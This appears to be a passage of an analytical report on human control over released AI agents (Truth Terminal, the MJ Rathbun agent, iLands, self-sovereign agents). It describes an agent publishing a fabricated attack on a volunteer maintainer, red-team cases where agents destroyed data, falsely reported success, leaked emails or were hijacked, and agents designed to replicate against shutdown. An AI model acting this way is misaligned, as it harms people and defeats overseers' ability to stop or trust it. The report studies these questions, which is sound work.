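The phrase "AI millionaire" implies that Truth Terminal influenced buyers, owned assets and acted without human steering. The evidence for its influence is good. GOAT was an unknown coin, about two hours old, when the account endorsed it, and within a week it was worth more than $250 million. On 21 October, the account briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, whose price rose by 30 percent within hours. Some buyers may have been betting on the publicity about an AI with its own money, but that publicity also depended on the agent's posts. Truth Terminal could have had this influence without being autonomous, just as a horoscope can lead readers to buy lottery tickets without choosing to.

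The claim that Truth Terminal owns the coins is much weaker. People sent them to a wallet with the agent's name on it, but Ayrey controlled that wallet, and the reason for the planned non-profit is that an AI system cannot legally own property. Index.vn quotes him comparing the arrangement to the "trust fund of a child star", but a child star owns the money in the trust. Calling the coins the agent's property mainly describes how the donors and Ayrey wanted them to be used.

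Ayrey could steer Truth Terminal by rejecting any post he reviewed, including the one that mattered most financially. An agent can have great influence without any independence. ChaosGPT was much closer to the opposite case, in which nobody steers the agent and it has no influence.

### Whose decisions produced the wealth

Almost every step toward the money was a human decision. Ayrey trained the model, gave it an account and approved the endorsement. Andreessen followed the account, paid it and drew attention to it. Helm, writing for the technology publication The Information, connects that attention to the creation of the GOAT coin. An anonymous person created the coin, traders bought it, and holders gave some away because they hoped the agent would promote their coins. Afterwards, Ayrey and the council decided to keep most of the coins.

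The agent wrote the text that gave people something to trade on, and it also proposed raising money with a token. In an Infinite Backrooms conversation after Andreessen's grant, it listed "token launch to get $5MM" among its goals, along with getting more computing power and making strange films. Nobody carried out that plan. Someone else launched the coin that succeeded, and the agent's money came as gifts, so the plan is weak evidence that the agent earned its fortune.

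Most people who traded GOAT did not make a profit. Yu and colleagues calculated gains and losses for 287,946 wallets up to the end of February 2026. Together, the holders gained $24.1 million, but only 35.8 percent of them made a profit and 53.8 percent lost money. The study also shows a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury. However, its method treats every coin that enters a wallet as a purchase at that day's price, so a donated coin that later becomes worthless counts as a loss. The treasury's loss therefore does not mean that the agent traded badly.

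### Whether a light filter leaves the agent in charge

Ayrey could defend Truth Terminal's independence by comparing himself to an editor, who chooses among a columnist's drafts but doesn't write the column. The model wrote the posts, invented the species and gave the same answer about GOAT in every branch. Ayrey told Walker that he had to let it tweet, and compared the agent to a badly behaved dog that was in a sense walking him. If the filter only removed occasional harmful posts, the agent would have posted much the same things without it.

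Whether that is right depends on how much the drafts differ. If the model endorses a coin in a fraction *p* of its drafts, the chance that at least one of *n* independent drafts contains an endorsement is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in ten, a person who reads ten drafts has a 65 percent chance of finding an endorsement to publish. The audience would then see an enthusiastic agent, although the model usually declined. But if *p* is close to 1, the choice of draft makes almost no difference.

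Ayrey's account puts GOAT in the second situation, and if it is accurate, he did not create the endorsement by choosing which drafts to publish. But this is only his account, and he had a financial interest in the coin because others had given him 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000 at the time. He said he had not traded any of it. An outsider could check how much his choices matter by comparing the rejected drafts with the published ones.

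He also influenced the answer before selecting a draft. He had trained the model on text about Goatse, then asked it directly about a coin named after its own joke, which made a "yes" very likely. He could still be the main reason for the answer even if he honestly reported that the model had answered freely.

The objection is partly right about authorship, since the agent supplied the words and probably the attitude, but it does not show that Ayrey lacked control. He could have refused to publish the endorsement even if every branch supported it, just as an editor can refuse a column that the writer sincerely believes in. He had refused other posts, so his approval was not a formality.

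### How common hidden steering is

Truth Terminal inspired many imitators, and Yu and colleagues conducted the broadest study of them. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) calls their study the most systematic audit of the category to date. Yu and colleagues started with 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that carried an AI label and had recorded trading between October 2024 and November 2025, and added data on projects with venture funding. They could classify 1,035 as trading or investment agents. They selected ten of these for closer study, looking for large projects with a range of strategies, so the ten are not a random sample.

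Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled money. Two followed passive strategies such as depositing funds to earn interest, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four projects had public wallet addresses, but even for those the researchers could not verify whether the software or a person had signed the transactions. A blockchain records which wallet sent a payment, but not who or what decided to send it.

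The researchers also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, the two main platforms for building such agents. Virtuals had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, but its team said that most were basic connections to outside services and "not a ton" had advanced execution. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. These statements are fairly credible because both teams would benefit from making their agents sound more capable.

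Yu and colleagues conclude that most agents do not trade autonomously, but ten selected projects and two sets of interviews are limited evidence for so broad a claim. The study also does not measure hidden steering directly. An agent that only advises and leaves every trade to its user is less autonomous than its marketing may suggest, but no one is secretly operating it. The evidence better supports the conclusion that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an agent is trading autonomously, even when they can see every transaction.

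People invested despite poor evidence of autonomy. In a separate analysis of 11 projects, including Truth Terminal, the treasuries had a net gain of $34.3 million by the end of February 2026, while 925,323 token-holding wallets had together lost $191.7 million. The top 1 percent of profitable wallets had made 81.4 percent of all gains.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent made a payment. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined x402, a system that lets software pay for data or services on the web. A server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's software sends the request again with a signed authorization to pay. A go-between called a facilitator then checks the authorization and records the payment on a blockchain. Any simple script can make these payments, so x402's volume is not a reliable measure of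 how much AI agents spend, although people often treat it as one.

Hodge found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions since May 2025. He removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then used two tests to identify agents. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who met the looser test accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining money, or roughly $1.9 million, and those who met the stricter test accounted for 0.6 percent, or roughly $150,000.

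The range depends heavily on the assumption that agents pay varying prices. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that repeatedly buys one service would look like a script, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, since a script can easily vary its payments. His tests separate likely agents from simpler programs but cannot detect a person who tells an agent what to buy.

Unlike with Truth Terminal, no person reviews an x402 payment between the software's signature and the transfer. Spending by likely agents without such a review is small, at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, Circle's dollar-linked token, so Circle could still freeze an agent's funds even if the agent had never dealt with the company.

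## Unused control: agents left running without supervision

Andy Ayrey says he approved Truth Terminal's posts before publication. The person behind MJ Rathbun, an agent that wrote code and kept a blog, says they did not approve its posts beforehand. In February 2026, the agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its owner left it running for another six days, although they could apparently have stopped it at any time.

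Unused control means that someone holds the control powers over an agent but does not exercise them. It differs from an inability to intervene, as when an owner has lost the server password, because the person could intervene if they tried. However, an owner who has stopped checking on an agent may look again too late for intervention to help.

### A refused contribution

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who review proposed changes to it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI coding tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project began to require a human who could show that they understood the code.

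MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, proposed a small change to three files that cut the time for one operation by 36 percent in the agent's own test. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which marks work that maintainers leave for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, because the point was to teach somebody. He closed the agent's request because the task was for humans. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

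Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), an 11 February post on the agent's blog, reports that the public attack came two hours after the agent submitted the code. In that time, the agent looked up Shambaugh's record, found that he had contributed a similar improvement himself, published a post calling him a hypocrite and linked to it under the closed request. The attack, about 1,100 words long, attributed the refusal to insecurity and prejudice and presented invented details as fact. The agent's list of next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

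Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's movements from public records on GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. It published the attack eight hours in. It also published an apology during that period, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

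### What the operator knew

The operator, as Shambaugh calls the releaser, came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, so they told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did. Scheduled tasks prompted it to check for replies and look for new projects, and it managed the schedule itself.

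The operator also told the agent to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. This made the blog the operator's main source of information about the agent, as well as one of the agent's main ways of affecting other people. An operator who relied on it would learn of an attack only after the agent had published it.

It is unknown how often the operator checked on the agent. The operator describes supervising it minimally, with replies of five to ten words such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", handing back a decision the agent had brought to them. After the attack, the agent reported the bad reception, and the operator replied that it should act more professionally. The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand.

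The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back and champion free speech, but not to be offensive or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, so they may not have known what instructions their agent was following.

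All of this comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. A reader of *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These estimates are the judgement of one person, who was careful but was also the target of the attack.

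The speed of the research and the long run of activity suggest that a human didn't do the work by hand. They are weaker evidence against a human giving the order, since an agent that runs for 59 hours can still receive a message in the eighth hour. Somebody created a RATHBUN crypto coin an hour or two after the story spread, which would give an operator a motive for staging it, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely to have created the coin. The apology and the absence of further attacks make a deliberate provocation less likely. Shambaugh's ordering of the explanations seems right, and the rest of the analysis treats the operator's account as broadly true.

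### What the operator could have done

The operator could stop the agent by shutting down its machine. Shambaugh asked the operator to do this, and by about 19 February the agent's GitHub account was inactive. In a farewell to the agent, the operator wrote that "things just didn't work out". An inactive account doesn't prove that the program has stopped, but neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports any difficulty in stopping it.

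The operator could also change the agent's instructions. After the attack, they told it to act more professionally, and a comment from the agent's account mentions further guidance to work problems out with maintainers and not waste effort arguing. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. No second attack followed, though the guidance may not be the reason. The same comment included a question about what an operator could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note"; this operator could have turned it off.

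The operator could have vetoed posts only if the agent sought approval before each one, and they had told it to stop asking. They could have taken back the accounts at any time. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, so they could evidently publish there and presumably could have removed the attack.

GitHub hosted both the blog and the code, so it could also have removed the attack and closed the account, although Shambaugh asked it to keep the account as a public record. Each model provider could have refused to serve the agent, but the operator habitually switched models, which made a refusal easy to get around. Shambaugh's statement that no central actor can shut down OpenClaw agents is true of the agents as a group, but this one did nearly all its visible work through GitHub.

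### Knowledge and time

The operator could have prevented the attack by requiring approval or watching closely, but did neither. If their account is true, they did not know that night that there was anything to prevent. They controlled the agent as a whole, since they could stop it at any time, but they had no working control over that post.

A control power is therefore usable only if its holder also learns of a reason to use it, and learns early enough to make a difference. A landlord with a key can turn off a tenant's overflowing bath, but this will save the ceiling below only if somebody downstairs phones in time.

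If an agent acts every five minutes and its owner checks on it once a day, it can take up to 288 actions between checks. If one of them is harmful and comes at a random moment, the owner finds it after 12 hours on average, when the agent has taken about 144 more. When checks are *T* hours apart, the chance that one falls within a particular stretch of *w* hours is *w*/*T*, provided *w* is no longer than *T*. A daily check would therefore have a 2/24, or one in twelve, chance of falling in the two hours between MJ Rathbun's code and its attack.

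| Owner checks | Most actions between checks | Average wait before the owner sees a harmful action | Chance of a check within a given two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 12 | 30 minutes | 100% |
| Once a day | 288 | 12 hours | 8.3% |
| Once a week | 2,016 | 3.5 days | 1.2% |

These figures are too favorable to the owner because they assume a check reveals everything. At 30 seconds per action, reading a day's log would take nearly two and a half hours, and most people would skim it. A check halfway through those two hours might also have shown nothing worse than an agent reading a maintainer's public record.

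Delay weakens some of an owner's powers more than others. An owner who checks daily cannot effectively veto the actions of an agent that does not wait for permission, but can still stop the agent from doing more. Deleting a post late removes the original, but not the copies or the opinions readers have already formed about the person it names.

An approval step solves the problem by making the agent wait for its owner, but it also makes the agent much slower. If the owner checks once a day, each approval would take 12 hours on average, which defeats the purpose of an agent that works through the night. An owner might reasonably require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing something about a named person. Under that rule, the agent would have needed approval for the attack on Shambaugh but not for the bug fixes.

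### Owners and agents in *Agents of Chaos*

The MJ Rathbun case has no complete log, so *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week attempt to break six OpenClaw agents, shows more clearly what owners miss. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted use of a command line, with administrator rights in some cases. In much of the testing, people other than the owner made requests to an agent.

In one case, someone who did not own the agents asked two of them to keep responding to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days before the owner intervened. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), roughly the length of a short novel. Because the cost was trivial and the researchers had set up the loop deliberately, the case is weak evidence of how fast an ordinary owner would notice. It does show that one request from a stranger can keep an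 agent busy for more than a week without anyone renewing it. In a related test, an agent asked to monitor a file left two programs running on the owner's machine with no condition for ending, and reported that the setup was complete.

Another owner learned about a problem only afterwards. A researcher had asked the owner's agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. The agent also reported that the secret was gone, which would have misled an owner who relied on its reports, because the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's website, where the owner could see it.

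Agents also used up an owner's storage without telling him, and gave other people's emails to someone with no right to them. These are weaker examples of an unaware owner, because the researcher who filled the storage had asked the owner to measure it, and in one of the email tests the owner was a fictional character. The study was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

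Two incidents bear more directly on whether unused control is still control. In one, an agent under pressure from a researcher whose name it had published spent over an hour promising to leave the chat server. Its owner then told it that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and it agreed at once to stay. The owner had kept his power over the agent throughout. In the other incident, an owner saw two agents apparently replying to each other without end, panicked and took one of them down. A person, it turned out, had been prompting them every few messages. That owner had the power and the time to intervene, but was mistaken about the reason for doing so.

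An absent owner can also lose some control over an agent without noticing. A researcher used the owner's display name in a new private channel and persuaded an agent to erase its files and reassign administrative access. The owner still had the underlying machine and could repair the damage, but only after discovering it. Until then, someone else was giving the agent orders and the owner had no reason to suspect it.

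It is hard to say how often this happens outside a laboratory, because most evidence comes from people who were paying attention. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examined more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared on X for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. It found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and posted, so an agent that nobody watches is the least likely to appear in it, unless the agent affects someone who writes about it publicly.

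### Negligence as the simpler description

Many readers of Shambaugh's posts saw no need for new terms to describe the case. They thought the operator was careless and that talk of lost control only shifts the blame from a person to a machine. The operator started a program that could publish under its own name, told it not to stand down or ask questions, and did not look at what it produced. One commenter compared the operator to a person who pulls a trigger without looking and then denies responsibility for what the bullet hit. Shambaugh uses the words "negligence / apathy" for the version of events in which the operator wrote the combative instructions.

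The objection is strong because the operator was partly responsible for their own ignorance, having told the agent not to ask. It is stronger still for the days after the attack. The agent had reported the bad reaction by then, so the operator knew about it and could have shut the agent down, but left it running. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

However, negligence differs from unused control, and the two can occur together. Negligence is a judgement about how the owner behaved, which the law assesses in its own way. Control is unused if the agent would have stopped when told to, but nobody told it. A careless owner with a working off switch poses a different problem from one whose switch has failed, and Shambaugh could not tell which he faced because he could reach neither the owner nor the switch. The available evidence suggests that MJ Rathbun's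 operator was careless and left control unused, and does not support the claim that the operator had lost control of the agent.

A few records could change that verdict, and the most useful would be the operator's timestamped messages to the agent. If they showed that the agent ignored an order to take the attack down, this would be defeated control, however careless the operator had been beforehand. If they showed that the operator told the agent to write the attack, it would be misuse, and the agent's supposed independence would be a cover story. If they included only the short replies that the operator quoted, negligence would adequately describe the operator's conduct.

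The edit history of the personality file would show whether the operator or the agent wrote the lines about not standing down. If the agent wrote them, the file changed without the operator's knowledge. That would help explain the operator's ignorance but not necessarily excuse it, since they could have read the file. The machine's records would show whether the first attempt to shut the agent down succeeded and whether any copy was running elsewhere. Shambaugh asked for the file's history while the operator was still unknown. He received a single version of the file, and he has no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub.

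## Surrendered control: agents meant to run without an owner

MJ Rathbun's operator neglected the agent but kept its passwords, so they could end the experiment at any time. Other releasers want to make themselves unable to interfere. Surrendered control means someone knowingly gives up one or more control powers over an agent. Unlike someone who has only left a power unused, they must regain it before they can use it, which may be impossible.

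### Giving up one power at a time

A releaser can give up some of the four powers and keep the others. Someone who destroys their only copy of a wallet key can no longer take back the money, but can still stop the agent if they have the server login. Nous Research, which helped build an agent called TEE_HEE in October 2024, says the agent's makers gave up access to its accounts for seven days but could still switch off the machine.

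It also matters whether the surrendered control passes to someone else. If the hobbyist with the lighthouse account gives the server login to a friend, the friend can now stop the agent. If the hobbyist deletes the only copy, no owner can stop it, though the hosting company still can. The hobbyist surrenders control either way, but only deleting the login moves the agent toward having no owner.

A releaser who promises not to interfere but keeps the password still has control, even if they never use it. Outsiders can rarely tell such a promise from a real surrender, so some releasers want to prove that they have given up a power. People would have less reason to suspect Andy Ayrey of steering Truth Terminal if he had no way to choose its posts.

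### Self-sovereign agents

The most complete surrender would leave an agent that needs nobody. Qu and colleagues call this a self-sovereign agent, meaning an agent that pays for its own operation and persists without continuing human participation. Their definition has four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent can run programs and use online services without a person overseeing it in real time.
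- Resource autonomy: it can obtain, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, which makes it hard for any single party to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep working when conditions change.

Only persistence directly conflicts with human control. An agent could have the other three properties and still stop as soon as its owner deleted the server. Persistence is also weaker than the word "sovereign" implies, because the definition only requires that shutdown be difficult for any one party acting alone. A model provider, several hosting companies and a token issuer might still be able to shut the agent down together.

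The agent does not set its own goals either. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective set by the developer, such as survival or steady revenue, and do not rewrite it. Such an agent would follow its instructions just as ChaosGPT did, but there might be nobody left who could give it new ones.

### The powers that remain at each level

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to full self-sovereignty. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing and means of payment. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on one host or account. A Level 3 agent can keep running on other machines when it loses one, and a Level 4 agent can also adapt when platforms act against it.

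They explain how people could stop an agent at the lower levels and why this is harder at the higher ones. The rest of the table follows from what the agent holds at each level, assuming the releaser has not kept a special way to intervene.

| Level | Stop | Change instructions | Veto | Take back money and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Yes: end the process or revoke the credentials | Yes | Yes, with an approval step | Yes |
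| 2. Self-funding | Yes: shut down the host, whatever the agent's balance | Yes, with access to the machine | Only if spending still needs approval | Accounts perhaps; money only with a copy of the key |
| 3. Replicating | Only by removing copies faster than new ones appear | Only for copies that someone can reach | Unlikely | Issuers may be able to freeze some tokens |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | As at Level 3, but a method that works once may stop working | Unlikely to last, since the agent can modify itself | Unlikely | As at Level 3 |

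The largest drop in human control comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, someone can stop the agent by shutting down one machine, but from Level 3 on, a releaser who wants to stop it may need help from companies that don't know it exists.

The levels describe what an agent can do, which is separate from whether a person has surrendered control of it. Someone who releases a simple Level 1 agent can throw away every password, leaving it without an owner until its prepaid credit runs out and it stops. The developer of a Level 3 agent could keep control by building in a command that shuts down every copy. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, though they consider one a near-term possibility.

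### What a wallet changes

Companies that sell crypto wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because it can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim as a misconception. They argue that "autonomy" has different meanings in AI and in cryptocurrency, and that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous in either sense.

Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can have a lot of execution autonomy and no intelligence. It might only release a payment on a certain date, but nobody can easily stop it. Today's AI agents usually have considerable intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, because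 an administrator can shut down the server they run on.

A wallet lets an agent make payments without waiting for a person to approve each one. It does not make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. Allen and colleagues add that automated payments do not require cryptocurrency, because software can also pay through conventional financial companies.

Of the four powers, a wallet can remove the veto over spending, and it removes the power to take back the money if nobody else has the key. It doesn't affect the power to stop the agent, which fits Qu and colleagues' description of Level 2. An agent would need execution autonomy to reach Level 3, and a wallet alone doesn't provide that. The two papers therefore disagree less about wallets than their tone suggests.

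Allen and colleagues still warn that combining AI agents with decentralization and cryptocurrency can create unstoppable agents, and they call for research into which threats are realistic and which countermeasures would work. Their warning is consistent with their scepticism about wallets because it concerns agents that also run on infrastructure no single administrator controls.

### Breaking even, or living on a gift

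Under the definition, a self-sovereign agent has to pay its own way. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

Here E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and *C* is its operating cost over the same period. The cost includes calls to the language model, other paid tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Failed attempts can cost a lot if the agent often has to restart tasks.

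Suppose an agent costs $12 a day to run and earns $9. Without savings, it would soon stop. If an admirer gives it $50,000, about the value of Marc Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal, the money covers the $3 daily loss for about 16,667 days, or more than 45 years. The agent never becomes profitable, but for practical purposes the gift replaces the income it lacks.

| Situation | Daily loss | How long the gift lasts |
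|---|---|---|
| $50,000 gift, agent earns $9 a day | $3 | 45 years |
| $50,000 gift, agent earns nothing | $12 | 11 years |
| Gift falls to $5,000 in value, agent earns $9 a day | $3 | 4.6 years |
| Gift falls to $5,000 in value, agent earns nothing | $12 | 14 months |

The lower rows matter because people tend to give agents cryptocurrency, which can lose most of its value. But a gift in a stable currency earning 2.2 percent interest a year would cover the $3 loss indefinitely. The assumed cost of $12 a day is low for an agent that works around the clock. Qu and colleagues mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour under some conditions, or $24 a day.

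An agent is very unlikely to run for 45 years on such a gift. Long before then, the company behind its model would probably have withdrawn the model, or the server would have failed with nobody there to repair it. The calculation only shows that an agent won't necessarily stop for lack of money. The break-even condition is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can outlast its owner's interest, because an agent with a rich donor can run for years without ever breaking even.

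A gift also differs from a subsidy, because a sponsor who pays the bill every month can stop the agent by not paying. A donor who sends coins to a wallet they do not control gives up control over the money when they send it, even if they think of the gift as a joke, so they cannot stop the agent this way.

### Agents looking for work

In September 2026, a large number of agents began trying to pay their own running costs by emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with offers to work for small fees. People had set them up on iLands, a platform that gives agents an identity, a memory and a way to send email. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists some of the offers he and a colleague received, including a fact-check for $20 and descriptions of what can be seen on street-view maps. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a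 dozen messages in three days, most offering research for about $25.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler he had received about 40 emails in a week. Most asked for donations or payment for work. An agent called Yun wrote to Tangermann that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, and that the service it advertised had received no orders in 26 days.

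Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, published figures about the platform's economy in a statement that Smith (2026) reposted. iLands had more than 27,000 agents, which each spent an average of 230 "tokens" a day. Tokens are the platform's unit of account, and 1,000 of them correspond to roughly $1 of computing. An average agent therefore cost about 23 cents a day, so a $20 sale would have covered almost three months. New agents began with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average rate.

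Only 173 agents had run out of tokens, but this is weak evidence that the others were earning enough to keep running, because many could still have been spending their starting allowance. At the average rate, Yun's 26 days without an order would have used about 6,000 tokens, well within the range new agents receive. Tang also said the company was covering much of the cost.

The emails are not good evidence about the typical agent either. An agent with plenty of customers has less need to write to strangers, and the people who reported on the messages were those who found them annoying. Many iLands agents clearly could not sell anything, but it is unclear how many could.

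Nobody had surrendered control of these agents. After Sebo complained, Tang said that a review had found no human orchestration behind the emails, and the company added an unsubscribe link. It could presumably also block the emails altogether. The threat of being shut down was exaggerated, because an agent with no tokens enters what Tang calls "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. The agents needed to earn because of a rule that the company had written and could change.

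### Spore.fun and success by token price

Spore.fun tried a different way of making agents support themselves. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a blockchain company, developed it as an experiment in artificial evolution in which each agent had its own crypto token. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "child" agents once its token reached a fully diluted valuation (which includes tokens that don't exist yet) of 500,000, presumably in dollars. Agents that performed poorly were supposed to die out. The experiment produced at least three generations.

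*Conversable Complexity* (2026) treats Spore.fun as a step toward more open-ended artificial life because the agents' success depended on markets and online attention rather than on a test written by the designers. That describes the selection fairly, but it doesn't show that the agents could earn enough to support themselves. A high valuation shows that traders were willing to pay for a token, not that customers were paying for an agent's work. As with GOAT, most of the value belonged to token holders.

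Holders of a parent agent's token also voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children, so humans helped write the next generation's instructions, though they could not necessarily change the parent's. Qu and colleagues describe both Spore.fun and Truth Terminal as economically limited, because most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually a memecoin. Such agents have no other income to fall back on if a platform changes its rules or traders lose interest.

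### Whether agents can do paid work

The main evidence on more ordinary earning power comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests agents on 240 real projects from the freelance website Upwork, in areas such as design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the work of the professional who did the original job. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

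Qu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that agents still struggled to earn money, citing an automation rate of 2.5 percent, the best score when the test came out in 2025. That figure is now far out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

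A rough calculation shows what this means for breaking even. The average project in the test was worth $633 and the median project $200. In July, the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If an agent is paid only for acceptable work, and is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, its expected revenue is the automation rate multiplied by the price:

| Model | Automation rate | Expected revenue, average project | Expected revenue, median project |
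|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

If each attempt cost the full $150, Fable 5 would have lost money even on the average project. Fable 5.2 would make about $111 on the average project but lose $67 on the median one. It would break even only on projects priced at $363 or more. These figures are only illustrative, since $150 was a limit and not the typical cost, and Fable 5.2 may cost more or less to run. But they suggest that the best agents are now close to covering their running costs through freelance work, which was not true a year earlier.

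The test leaves out the part of freelancing that the iLands agents failed at. It provides a client, a brief and the necessary files for each project, and excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients. An agent without an owner would have to find customers, persuade them to trust it and get them to pay. It would also compete with the model it runs on. Tangermann points out that his publication had no reason to buy articles from an iLands agent when it could generate them for free with ChatGPT.

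Results from ordinary office work are also less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

However, an agent does not need to be a good general employee to survive. Qu and colleagues argue that it could specialize in a narrow kind of work, or run only when it had profitable work. They cite a builder's LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, more than twice the $12 a day in the earlier example, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one week and was reported by the agent's builder. An ownerless agent also has no investors to satisfy, so it could keep running on a profit margin that would make a human business close.

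### Who would give up a profitable agent

A developer whose agent made money would have an obvious reason to keep control of it. Qu and colleagues reply that independence can also profit the developer, because an agent that does not rely on one platform is less likely to lose everything when that platform suspends its account. This is a good argument for making an agent hard for others to stop, but a much weaker one for giving up one's own control, since a developer who cannot reach the agent's money does not benefit from its higher earnings. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before agents with fully independent wallets.

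People who do not want the money are therefore more likely to surrender control fully. Qu and colleagues compare them to the creators of Bitcoin and of GNU, a free operating system, who released their work as experiments and not for profit. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not eliminate them. That is plausible, but it is a weak claim, because one surviving agent would make it true even if hosting companies had shut down every other one within a day.

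The need to earn could also change what an agent does. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to sustain its revenue may discover that spam, fraud or other illegal work pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. The iLands emails were a mild example: agents with little to sell sent unwanted messages to many strangers. Tang could respond by adding an unsubscribe link and considering limits on how many emails the agents send. A developer who had surrendered the power to change an agent's instructions would have to ask the email provider to block the agent.

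## How published definitions of loss of control treat released agents

Governments and researchers have published several definitions of loss of control, mostly with large AI companies in mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often leaves control itself undefined. The definitions therefore differ on whether a released agent counts as a case of loss of control, even when nobody disputes the facts, such as that the developer has thrown away the agent's passwords.

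### Outside anyone's control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of AI risks by an international group of experts, gives the strictest definition. The definition applies only when general-purpose AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The word "anyone" excludes most released agents from the definition. An agent whose owner has vanished is still under someone's control if a hosting company could wipe its server, even if the company doesn't know about the agent. The person in control also doesn't have to be authorized. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and took over its administrative access, so the owner lost control for a while, but the agent was under the researcher's control.

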